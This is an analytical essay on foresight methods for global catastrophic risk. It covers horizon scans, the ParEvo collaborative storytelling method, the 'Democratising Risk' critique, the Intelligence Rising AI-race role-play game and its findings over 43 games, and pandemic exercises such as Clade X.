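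Experts named the right vaccine technology three years early but expected it to become most relevant after 2027. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines built on messenger RNA, a platform of this kind, in December 2020. A government that trusted the experts' date would have delayed work on the technology. The 2020 panel may have made the same mistake when it placed pig organs for human transplants more than ten years away. Surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, though he died two months later and routine use is still some way off. The accuracy of the dates is hard to judge because they depend on "relevance", which Wintle and colleagues call a subjective and fuzzy measure.

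The look back leaves out the other 16 issues and the 50 or so that the 2017 panel discarded. Without the discarded issues, nobody can tell whether the selection added anything. If they have turned out to matter just as much as the selected ones, the months of scoring and discussion achieved little. The material for this comparison is already public for the 2020 scan, because Kemp and colleagues published the anonymous score sheets. They also call for reviews of accuracy, and cite one that found 14 of 18 predictions accurate in an older Delphi study on health care.

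Horizon scans can influence decisions. Wintle and colleagues report that a similar scan in Antarctic science led to roadmaps that national programmes used to guide investment, and that Britain's Natural Environment Research Council drew on conservation scans in its planning. In both cases, an institution with a budget already wanted the results, but the biological scans had no such audience. Wintle and colleagues deliberately left policymakers out, and suggested inviting them to a later exercise to choose the issues that were easiest to act on. The advice on the lists is correspondingly vague. The 2020 panel's entry on gene drives in farming, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, said that "policy-makers will need to be vigilant" without specifying which policymakers.

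### ParEvo: a story with many authors

A horizon scan produces separate issues but doesn't show how one event might lead to another. In 2019 Rick Davies, a consultant who evaluates aid programmes, built ParEvo, which starts from the events. Davies, Hobson and colleagues (2023) explain in *ParEvo* that aid planners usually describe only the future they hope for and put everything else in a table of risks. Davies wanted a way to explore many futures without predicting any of them.

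He modelled the procedure on evolution, in which organisms vary and only some leave descendants. A facilitator writes a seed paragraph. Each participant, working alone and anonymously, adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everybody then reads all the new paragraphs, picks one, and continues it, again without seeing the others' choices. A paragraph that nobody continues is extinct, and participants cannot return to it in later rounds.

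Here is an invented example with three participants, Ana (A), Ben (B) and Chloe (C), over three rounds:

```
Seed: A laboratory discovers that a vial of modified flu virus is missing.
|
+-- A1: The health ministry warns neighbouring countries that day.
|   +-- B2: Inspectors find the vial in the wrong freezer.
|       +-- C3: Parliament pays for an audit of all laboratories. SURVIVES
|
+-- B1: The laboratory keeps quiet.
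|   +-- A2: A technician tells a newspaper. EXTINCT
|   +-- C2: Fever cases appear in a foreign port.
|       +-- A3: Two governments blame each other and close borders. SURVIVES
|       +-- B3: Routine hospital tests catch the outbreak early. SURVIVES
|
+-- C1: Newspapers accuse a rival state of theft. EXTINCT
```

In the second round, Ana and Chloe both continued Ben's paragraph, while Ben continued Ana's. Nobody took up Chloe's rival state, so that branch ended. The finished tree has nine paragraphs, two abandoned branches and three complete storylines, two of which share a beginning and separate only in the last round.

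The number of complete storylines is a poor guide to how many futures are possible, because each person who writes in the last round adds one ending. Three writers therefore always produce three storylines. A branch ends when no one continues it, not because the group has judged it unlikely. Chloe's rival state may be quite plausible, but Ana and Ben found something else more interesting to write about.

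After the last round, participants vote for the surviving storylines they think are most likely, least likely, most desirable and least desirable. For each storyline, the facilitator subtracts the "least" votes from the "most" votes and plots the scores on a chart of likelihood against desirability. If Ana and Ben both call the early detection story (B3) the most likely, and Chloe calls it the least likely, its likelihood score is 2 − 1 = 1. Participants also sort the stories into two piles by what they see as the most significant difference between them, and report what surprised them.

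### CSER's two exercises

In November 2021, CSER researchers Tom Hobson and Lara Mani ran the first full exercise, on how the world might govern the risks of biological research. Hobson recruited 11 internationally recognised experts. They wrote about the following four years, according to CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures* (2022), a webinar announcement from a centre for evaluating development work. The experts met only after finishing their writing and rating.

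SJ Beard of CSER ran the other exercise, on the future of global risk research, in the spring of 2022. The ten participants, mainly early-career researchers in the field, were visiting CSER after a conference. They saw one another every day but wrote alone.

| | Governing biological research | Future of global risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 recruited experts | 10 mainly early-career researchers |
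| Rounds | 8 | 8 |
| Paragraphs written | 80 | 77 |
| Surviving storylines | 11 | 9 |
| Extinct branches | 20 | 25 |
| First-round paragraphs with a surviving storyline | 4 | 2 |
| Directly contradictory ratings | 3, of which 2 on desirability | 4, of which 3 on likelihood |

The biology experts disagreed mostly about which futures were desirable. One expert chose as the best future a storyline that another chose as the worst. If specialists in the same subject disagree about that, they need more than better forecasts to agree on a policy.

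Their stories named 30 countries. Several participants separated the storylines by whether governance made real progress, or by whether change came from outside shocks or from within the system. Some were surprised to find assassinations of politicians, the return of smallpox, and a new pandemic from misused research by 2023. Others were surprised that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention didn't collapse in any of the stories.

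The published conclusions on biology go little further than this. Davies and colleagues write that participants would have to resolve their disagreements before agreeing on any action. They offer a simple guide to responses, such as preventing a likely and undesirable future or monitoring an unlikely one, but nobody had yet used it. Hobson and others sent the British government evidence on its biological security strategy in March 2022, but Davies and colleagues do not connect that evidence to the exercise. ParEvo's privacy policy limits publication of the stories, so readers cannot judge them for themselves.

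The global risk exercise produced clearer lessons. The participants study threats to civilisation, and over eight rounds they wrote about their own field. Six of the ten were surprised that the stories contained no major catastrophe. Participants also noticed how few research communities featured and how dramatically single individuals changed events. One theme alone, individual researchers as agents of change, predicted with 72 per cent accuracy whether a contribution would survive. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. So writers seem to have had some preference for stories in which people like themselves made the difference.

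Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* that the field needs ways to resolve its conflicts, better plans for how its research would interact with a real catastrophe, and more thought about what it is trying to achieve and how to tell whether it is succeeding. These lessons are sensible, but a critic could have reached them without a branching story. The absence of a catastrophe from what the researchers wrote is harder to discover another way, because nobody was steering them towards that result.

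Participants seem to have liked the process. *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average enjoyment rating was above the midpoint in both exercises and that people made more than nine in ten of the expected contributions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warns in a guide that the work can also be stressful and time-consuming. Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Davies invented it, and CSER paid him for technical advice during the exercises.

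CSER has since used ParEvo to explore how the world might govern geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Outside CSER, Solidarity Action Network's *A History of Civic Space, 2024–2034* uses the method to imagine the next decade for civil society and includes a section on actionable ideas.

### The charge in "Democratising Risk"

Who gets to write these futures had already become a controversy. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, attacked the field from inside. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who had led the 2020 horizon scan, worked at CSER. Their target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's original and most influential way of thinking. They trace it mainly to Bostrom and find much of it in Ord. It combines three beliefs:

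- Transhumanism holds that there is value in humans using technology to become something beyond human.
- Total utilitarianism seeks the greatest possible sum of well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some decisions, people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Yet these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's typology includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" among existential catastrophes. Humans who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would therefore fall under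 the same heading as humans wiped out by nuclear war.

The critique of the field's methods begins with expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If there is a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, the expected number is 10⁵². Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would be worth 10³² lives, far more than the number of people alive today. With numbers like these, almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile, and the result depends on probabilities that nobody can check.

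Cremer and Kemp also object to studying dangers one at a time and asking whether each could kill everyone. They write that a field that looks for one hazard that could do so "will end up writing science fiction". Disasters can interact with one another and with weaknesses in society, and a modest volcanic eruption can do enormous damage if it hits vital infrastructure.

Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the field could make catastrophe more likely. Bostrom has argued that preventing some technological disasters might require surveillance and policing everywhere, which an authoritarian state could take over. Ord ranks AI as the largest risk but supports research into building a safe version of AGI rather than stopping or delaying it. Cremer and Kemp find this inconsistent, since existential risk researchers are often willing to stop dangerous biological experiments. They suspect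 that AI gets gentler treatment because it is central to the utopia. They cite the 1976 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon as evidence that the world can abandon a technology, since the treaty seems to have curtailed research into military weather control.

They recommend separating the science of catastrophes from the ethics of what humanity should become, stating assumptions openly, borrowing methods from disaster research, and giving more people a say through surveys and organised deliberation.

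### The replies

Formal rebuttals are hard to find, and Cremer and Kemp answer the most obvious objections themselves. One is that scholars only explore ideas and do not govern anyone. They respond that the field seeks influence, and that Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, and a report by the UN Secretary-General had both mentioned existential risk. A defender could also call Bostrom's surveillance proposal a thought experiment, but he published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk.

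Ord has a better defence on values. He leaves humanity's "potential" open and proposes making the world safe first, then holding a "Long Reflection" in which humanity decides what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot protect their potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that agreement is possible about the worst outcomes, since hardly anyone wants a nuclear winter. Such agreement would cover much of the field's practical work, including most of its work on pandemics and nuclear war. The disagreement is sharpest over AI and over futures in which humanity survives but falls short of what some people hope for.

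Philosophers have also tried to account for several moral theories at once, weighting each by how plausible it seems. Cremer and Kemp welcome this but point out that total utilitarianism still tends to dominate the result when the calculation includes enormous future populations. They admit that a view can be unpopular and still right, as early opposition to slavery was, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

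Part of the description may also no longer fit the field. Beard and Torres (2024) identify three successive schools of thought, and only the first is explicitly techno-utopian. The second grew out of longtermism, and the third out of contact with other disciplines. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk posted on an online forum, rejects the standard definitions as transhumanist and uses a broader one that covers extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In 2024 Beard and Hobson reprinted *Democratising Risk* in an anthology of CSER research, so the centre has at least given the criticism a prominent place.

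### Does ParEvo answer the charge?

ParEvo partly addresses the complaint about hidden assumptions. Its tree keeps every branch, including the abandoned ones, whereas a formula for expected value combines several people's judgements into one number. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a professor. When one expert rates a future as the best and another rates it as the worst, the chart shows their disagreement about values.

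It does much less to address representation. Cremer and Kemp borrow a test from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. CSER's participants had no such power, but a random draw would have been very unlikely to produce 11 specialists in biological risk or ten researchers visiting Cambridge. Kemp, one of the field's critics, co-wrote the paper on the global risk exercise, but he was a colleague from the same centre. The facilitator also picks the participants, writes the seed, gives guidance before each round, and decides which ratings to collect.

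The horizon scans had a similar difficulty. Kemp and colleagues deliberately recruited more widely in 2020, and most participants still came from richer countries.

ParEvo does not require such narrow groups. Davies and others have run it with school students, United Nations volunteers and paid members of the British public, though only with about 10 to 15 people at a time. CSER could give the seed on biological research to several groups of randomly chosen citizens in different countries and compare their ratings with the experts'. If the citizens liked and feared the same futures as the experts, the criticism that the experts' values are unrepresentative would be somewhat weaker, at least on that subject.

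ParEvo would need a further step to identify dangerous remedies, because participants rate whole storylines, and a story may end happily despite a measure that would be disastrous in other circumstances. A group worried about surveillance would have to place it in each surviving storyline and ask who would control it and what would happen if they abused it.

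## Intelligence Rising: a role-play game about the race to advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies in a race to build advanced AI. They cover a decade or more of imagined history in an afternoon. All the players share a single story, which any of them can disrupt, whereas a ParEvo writer who dislikes where a story is heading can continue a different one. Three of the designers have described what they observed over 43 games. Their account also raises the question of how much designers can learn about the world from a game whose rules they wrote.

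### From a three-person role play to a rulebook

In July 2017 Avin visited FHI in Oxford and played through a possible future of AI with the researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. The scenario "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Avin was also surveying methods for studying the future, and *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) traces the game directly to that survey, which had identified role play as an important tool.

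For the next two years the game had almost no rules. Avin and two collaborators, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, tried it out at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 people. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Avin and colleagues wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious, so as a rule of thumb one action in ten was to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely. One group of three, playing the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, reached 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Somebody had also built AGI, and insiders' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

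Stories like this one are hard to compare, because each depends on who played and what the facilitator believed. Still, after trying out many roles, the designers concluded that teams that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate those who did had little to do and rarely changed how a game ended. But the facilitator decided what those teams could achieve, so this conclusion partly reflects the facilitator's own view of power. Avin and colleagues admit that their focus on powerful actors leaves out marginalised people's perspectives.

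A five-day workshop at FHI in late summer 2019 produced the first complete set of rules, for eight players. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. A second workshop followed in February 2020, before the pandemic forced the team to build an online version, which they began testing in April. In-person games resumed in 2022, and players looked up the game materials on laptops and phones. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that people online "tend to lose interest or work on emails".

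In 2022 the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over the game's development and use. The game now has five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form role play for large groups.

### The rules

Most games have four teams of two or three people, who play the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Microsoft or Baidu sometimes replaces one of the companies, and by 2025 players could also be OpenAI or DeepSeek. Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence over people and events), cyber power (hacking and defence against it) and budget. Teams also have a number of AI researchers, called "talent".

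A round takes about half an hour and covers two years. The teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team makes two kinds of move:

- It takes two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from passing a law to blockading an island. At least one must be public. The limit of two forces players to choose what deserves their attention.
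- It assigns all its talent to research projects, openly or in secret.

The facilitator resolves everybody's moves at once, tells the story of what happened, and passes on secret results privately.

Players choose research projects from a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. An early card in the language lane, a general language model, gives the team one unit of talent. Related cards include a product that continues a user's text, worth one unit of budget, and automated propaganda, worth one unit of soft power. Some applications also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can spend actions to reduce.

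At the fourth and highest level, basic research opens the way to two kinds of "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that acts to achieve goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of specialised systems that together could do the same work.

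The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, lists two ways for a team to win, but no shared victory. A team can safely develop either kind of transformative AI, or it can get one of its four scores three points above the next highest and keep it there for a full turn. Everybody loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops transformative AI with insufficient safety measures.

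A standard game has four to six rounds and takes around four hours. CSER says exercises often span ten to fourteen imagined years. In 2020 the designers listed this pace among the game's limitations because experts disagreed widely about how soon AI could transform society, and they made sure to tell players this afterwards. Such a fast pace seems more plausible now than it did then.

### One turn, with the dice

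The facilitator settles uncertain actions with several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 counts as a success. The chance of success on each die is therefore p = 1/3, and the chance that n dice produce at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ

The briefing does not fix how many successes an action needs, and that makes a large difference.

| Dice | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two |
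|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 6 | 91% | 65% |

The following invented round is set in 2030 and includes only the moves that matter. It assumes that one success is enough and uses the 2020 version's rule that a research project gets one die per unit of talent.

During the negotiations, Alphabet promises the American government that it will put safety first, and asks for light regulation in return. The teams then commit:

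- The United States publicly backs a bill that would make companies report their largest AI projects (two dice).
- China publicly calls for a summit on AI safety and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet's laboratory (four dice).
- Alphabet openly assigns two units of talent to safety research and secretly assigns three to the next level of the language lane.
- Tencent assigns three units of talent to an office assistant that will raise its budget.

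The facilitator rolls the dice. The American bill gets a 3 and a 4 and fails in Congress. Alphabet's safety project gets a 1 and a 4 and also fails, but its secret project gets a 2, a 3 and a 5, so the company has its breakthrough. China's hackers get a 6, a 1, a 5 and a 2 and copy it. Tencent succeeds too, and the facilitator announces that its assistant has put many clerks out of work, which lowers global stability by a point.

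Two teams now have the new system, nobody has made progress on safety, and the American players don't know about either copy. If Alphabet discovers the theft, it can't complain publicly without admitting it broke its promise.

The facilitator had a lot of influence over this. Another facilitator might well have ruled that entering a well-guarded laboratory takes two successes, which would have cut the hackers' chance from 80 to 41 per cent.

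### How the facilitators studied 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They published their reflections with a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, in the journal *Futures* in 2025.

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game. It asked who had played, what had happened in the early, middle, late and final stages, and how prominent each of eleven themes had been, such as espionage or military threats. To prepare for the study, Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, gave each of the three a summary of his own forms. The group agreed on three questions:

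1. What do policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
2. Which storylines, strategies and behaviour kept recurring?
3. How had running the game changed the facilitators' own views?

Each facilitator answered the questions alone in bullet points. The three then sorted the answers into clusters on a shared online board, with Saeri leading the session. The clusters for the second question became a table of recurring patterns.

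Writing alone first is a sensible precaution, and CSER's horizon scans use it for the same reason. But it could not make the three men independent of one another, because they had designed the game together and exchanged lessons from it for years. They had also decided the consequences of players' actions in each game, sometimes by different methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that facilitators varied in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and in how they judged whether an advanced AI system was safe, a judgement that often determines how a game ends.

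The records are also incomplete. Facilitators completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote client reports for about a quarter, so at least 15 or so games have neither. People probably remember dramatic games, such as those with a missile strike on a data centre, better than games of patient diplomacy. Readers can't easily correct for this bias because the paper mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games".

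Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and often worry about AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. Government bodies have no separate category, though three games count as "other". In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

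Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic, and it may have. Somebody who works at an AI company knows what such a company could plausibly do. Strikingly, even players who had thought about the dangers of a race went on to race. But players who have read a lot about reckless companies may simply imitate them. Similarly, the way players portrayed China's leaders probably reflects Western ideas about China more than how those leaders would act. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, though players in China may have joined one of the eight remote games.

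### Racing, and racing by country

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. They poached one another's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later projects. They also spent a lot of time telling both governments how important safety was. As transformative AI came within reach, companies trying to build it either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

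The rules clearly encourage racing. Players can't leave talent unused, and a company wins by building transformative AI safely before anyone else ruins its chances. But some evidence suggests that players would have raced anyway. Avin and colleagues described the same behaviour in the early structured games, before the designers had formalised the victory conditions. In almost all of them, players put all the resources they could into ever more advanced technology, even when they couldn't see its value and earlier advances had already proved dangerous. The victory conditions therefore can't be the whole explanation, although few such games had been played by then and a technology tree itself encourages players to keep advancing.

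In most of the 43 games, governments joined the race by backing companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, the two states competed directly, usually by trying to nationalise a company. Players divided along national lines with little prompting. The Chinese government and the Chinese company were separate teams with separate scores, but their players often spent most of their turns planning together without being told to. American officials used the early turns to win over American companies, which were much more likely to deceive their government than Chinese companies were.

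The roles encourage this, because each of the two countries has one government and one company, which pair up naturally. In 2020, after only a few structured games, the designers reported more variety, with stable alliances between governments as well as within countries. It would be interesting to see what happens with a European or Indian team.

One part of the pattern stems largely from how facilitators adjudicated the players' moves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that full nationalisation was acceptable in China but not in the West, which often gave China an advantage. When the American players tried it, the facilitator made them roll extra dice to represent resistance in Congress or the courts. This may be realistic, but the designers built it into the game, so the games provide no further evidence for it.

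More than one team often reached transformative AI on the final turn. Each of them then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure was enough to spoil the ending. If each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70 per cent with one system, 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) with two, and 34 per cent with three. This arithmetic doesn't depend on the game, and it is a good reason to worry about a close race if one unsafe system is enough for disaster and the failures are independent. But if every laboratory relied on the same flawed safety technique, the failures would not be independent, and a second system would add less risk because it would tend to fail in the same cases as the first.

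### Theft and attack

Early in a game, players mostly used cyber power to spy, steal ideas and sabotage research. Later it was often decisive. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power and could steal its rival's work. Pooling defences helped, but an attack could still succeed, depending on the dice. A theft on the last turn could turn a clear lead into a tie within minutes. Some players then negotiated, while others escalated or did nothing and let both blocs roll for safety.

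Theft is common partly because the game makes it convenient. Hacking has its own score, players can do it in secret, and a three-point lead in cyber power can win the game outright. The facilitators had the impression that a build-up of cyber power was more destabilising than a build-up of troops, but they recognise that this also reflects the game's design, since armies grow in public while cyber power can grow through private actions. They also noticed that many players seemed to regard hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than using force. This is one of the more informative observations in the paper because no rule of the game required players to think so.

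In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Military force rarely mattered much before that point. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often but seldom decided a game, although a Chinese blockade could slow American research. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. War never improved the outcome, because it destroyed data centres, caused the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush to deploy whatever they had.

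Real leaders would have more to lose from a war than the players did. A team that is about to lose anyway risks only its score by starting a war, and may even be tempted by a dramatic finish. The requirement to hold a three-point lead for a full turn also warns rivals that they are about to lose and gives them one last chance to prevent it. One would expect desperate attacks at the end under such rules. They could also happen in reality if a government believed that a rival's AI would leave it permanently powerless, since its leader would be in much the same position as the losing team.

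### Agreements and slow governments

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down AI or develop it jointly, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity broke it. After the teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it wanted to comply or try to defect, and indicated how easy defection would be, given the effort put into verification. The question might lead a player who hadn't thought of cheating to consider it. The game also ends soon after the most valuable technology appears, so a team that cheats on the last turn doesn't have to face the others afterwards, whereas governments that break treaties usually have to deal with their neighbours for decades.

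The treaties that players wrote in the last minutes were weak because the players ran out of time and hadn't settled how to check on one another. Audits could have exposed secret research, but players rarely made them a priority, even in games where such research was widespread. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a good ending was most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several in-game years, and then agreed on rigorous verification. Avin and colleagues had already noticed in 2020 that cooperation was easier if it began early, or if players recognised a common threat, for instance after a major accident.

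Even games with those careful treaties typically ended with a dice roll to determine whether the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that leaving humanity's survival to dice is "something that we should all find unacceptable". The designers use dice because they don't know whether safety methods will work. Players can experience what it feels like to depend on that uncertainty, but the games can't measure how large it is.

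Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments to clean up unless governments plan ahead. When this happens, it shows only that the rules work as intended. The rules do less to determine whether government players use their chances to plan ahead, and mostly they did not. They struggled to think of inventive regulations, and some were still dealing with misinformation while companies automated large parts of the workforce or came close to transformative AI. The players had two actions per turn and, in most cases, no experience of running a government department. A real ministry with hundreds of staff might do better, but it might also do worse, because players don't need a parliamentary majority to act.

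Sometimes governments in the game acted firmly on safety early on and then turned to other things. The published rules don't seem to require this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that real governments might also become complacent after a first burst of regulation, and pay attention again only after a serious accident. A minister could guard against that now by giving a safety agency a budget that doesn't depend on current news coverage.

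Changes in American leadership also strongly affected games. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that who held power in the United States was one of the biggest variables, and that the situation at the time was "really not looking good" for responsible development. AI was the decisive issue in the game's elections in only a few games, and then only near the end.

Changing one rule at a time across similar groups could show which patterns come from the players. Half the groups could play with the secret question about defection and half without it, or half could play with a shared victory for all four teams. A facilitator who had no part in the design could run some of the games. The 43 games don't allow such comparisons because they were mostly teaching sessions for whoever had booked one.

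### The policy tree, and what players learn

In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, based on research on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. Before then, government players had to invent every regulation themselves, while company players could choose from a tree of technologies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study. This keeps the 43 games they studied comparable, but it leaves out the games that could show whether governments were slow because the players lacked ideas. If players regulate earlier when they have a list of policies to choose from, a lack of ideas caused much of the delay. Real ministers have advisers to suggest policies, so they would then have less in common with the slow governments in the 43 games.

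The designers have had to revise other assumptions. In 2019 they made talent the scarce resource in research because the best researchers were gathering in a few laboratories, especially DeepMind. By the time they wrote up the 43 games, they thought computing power had become a dominant influence on who could compete.

As well as using the game to study the future, CSER wants to use it to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students, and to teach them lessons from research on AI governance. Early signs were that people enjoyed it. Most players at the first events said they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the subject. That doesn't show that they learned anything true. A vivid game could just as easily convince players that a race is inevitable, which would be a bad lesson for future officials.

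Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that later work would assess the game's effect on players. CSER surveys players before and after each exercise, and also collects observations made during play and the facilitator's own assessment. These surveys can show that players' opinions changed during the session. The researchers would need a similar group that spent the time on something else to find out whether the game did better than a good lecture, and they would have to survey players again months later to see whether any change lasted. Players often came from circles already concerned about AI risk, so results from people who began as sceptics would be the most useful.

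Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration, so that they see the need for some coordination on how AI is developed. That is a reasonable ambition for a teacher, but it is harder to reconcile with research, because a facilitator who hopes players will come away believing in cooperation also decides what happens to those who don't cooperate.

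### Science 2030

Technology Strategy Roleplay has since used the method in Science 2030, a game it designed with Google DeepMind about how AI may change science and, through it, society. In *Science 2030*, Brammer, Vora and colleagues argue that policy papers and round tables are often too slow or too vague for AI, and that even vivid written scenarios don't make people deal with the messiness of human decisions. They chose science because they think it could be AI's most consequential application, and because it meets the conditions for useful role play that Avin had taken from Parson and Armstrong. Policymakers, funders, universities and company laboratories have to work together despite having different incentives, timetables and ethical standards.

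The game appeared in public at the SXSW festival in London on 2 June 2026. The programme entry, SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), lists a 40-minute session with speakers from Google DeepMind, Technology Strategy Roleplay and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. They planned to present Science 2030 as a way to "windtunnel" the next five years of AI for science, and to lead the audience through a live horizon scan. An Intelligence Rising game takes about four hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed, so the festival audience could hardly have played anything comparable in 40 minutes.

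A drawback of the partnership is that Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, one of the companies whose behaviour Intelligence Rising dramatises. A company that helps design a game can influence which of its own choices come under scrutiny, so anyone using Science 2030 to shape policy should ask who wrote the scenario and who decides the outcomes. But the partners also control some of the decisions the game is about. Google DeepMind can change how it releases its scientific tools, and ARIA can change what it funds, without anyone else's agreement.

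## Pandemic exercises and what followed from them

In most pandemic exercises the organisers write the story beforehand, whereas players in Intelligence Rising invent much of it as they go. Players in pandemic exercises are usually more senior, and include former ministers, heads of health agencies and company executives. Some of them can act on what they hear. The organisers also publish recommendations for everyone else, so readers can check years later what came of those recommendations.

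### Why governments neglect the worst pandemics

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) proposed three ways for governments to reduce existential risk. One was that international bodies should plan for severe engineered pandemics and test the plans in exercises. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped choose the three from over 100 proposals. The project worked alongside FHI in Oxford, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for the report.

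The authors expected governments to neglect this unless they were pressed to act. One reason is free-riding, since a country that helps prevent a global catastrophe pays the full cost of its efforts but gets only a small share of the benefit. Most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they cannot vote. New technologies also create dangers that no existing treaty or agency fully covers.

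Psychology adds to the problem. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an existential catastrophe. They also struggle to care in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In a 1992 study, three groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Most existing exercises dealt with natural outbreaks or known diseases, usually in one country or region. An engineered virus might appear in several places at once and resist the usual countermeasures. Health officials would have to work with the police and intelligence services, because the right response depends partly on whether the outbreak was an attack or an accident. Governments might have to reveal how well prepared they are in a joint exercise, so the Global Priorities Project suggested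 starting with countries that already trust one another, such as European Union members.

An exercise can help with the psychology by giving people a vivid example to remember, but it doesn't change who pays. The report's main precedent is the American government's purchase of enough smallpox vaccine for every citizen in 2002. According to the report, this happened partly because an exercise had exposed how poorly prepared the country was. But Americans would receive the whole benefit of that vaccine, so their government had no temptation to wait for other countries to act. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had also made bioterrorism an urgent concern.

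### Clade X

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the Clade X pandemic exercise in Washington on 15 May 2018. Its director, Tom Inglesby, had commented on the Oxford report. Ten players, including former high-ranking officials and a serving congresswoman, acted as senior members of the American government in a series of National Security Council meetings (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018).

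In the scenario, a terrorist group had engineered a new virus that first broke out in Frankfurt and Caracas. Over the day, the players had to decide whether to restrict travel and how much to help other countries while Americans were dying too. The virus was only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, yet PreventionWeb's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* gives a final toll of 150 million deaths, 15 million of them in the United States.

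The organisers made six recommendations to the American government:

1. Develop the ability to make vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months.
2. Lead the creation of a stronger global health security system.
3. Build a public health system that can cope with a pandemic.
4. Plan how to use all the country's healthcare resources in a catastrophe.
5. Adopt an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.
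6. Prepare the national security community to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

The audience included officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and Congress, according to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. Inglesby said he wanted to give new decision-makers in the Trump administration some experience of a crisis, and many of the hard issues had remained unresolved through several administrations. That month, the White House merged the National Security Council's directorate for global health security into another office. The White House had probably decided on the merger before the exercise, but the merger was the opposite of what the sixth recommendation implied.

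CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes a second run of the exercise, held by an American think tank for players with more power to act, including three members of Congress and two senior administration officials.

### Event 201

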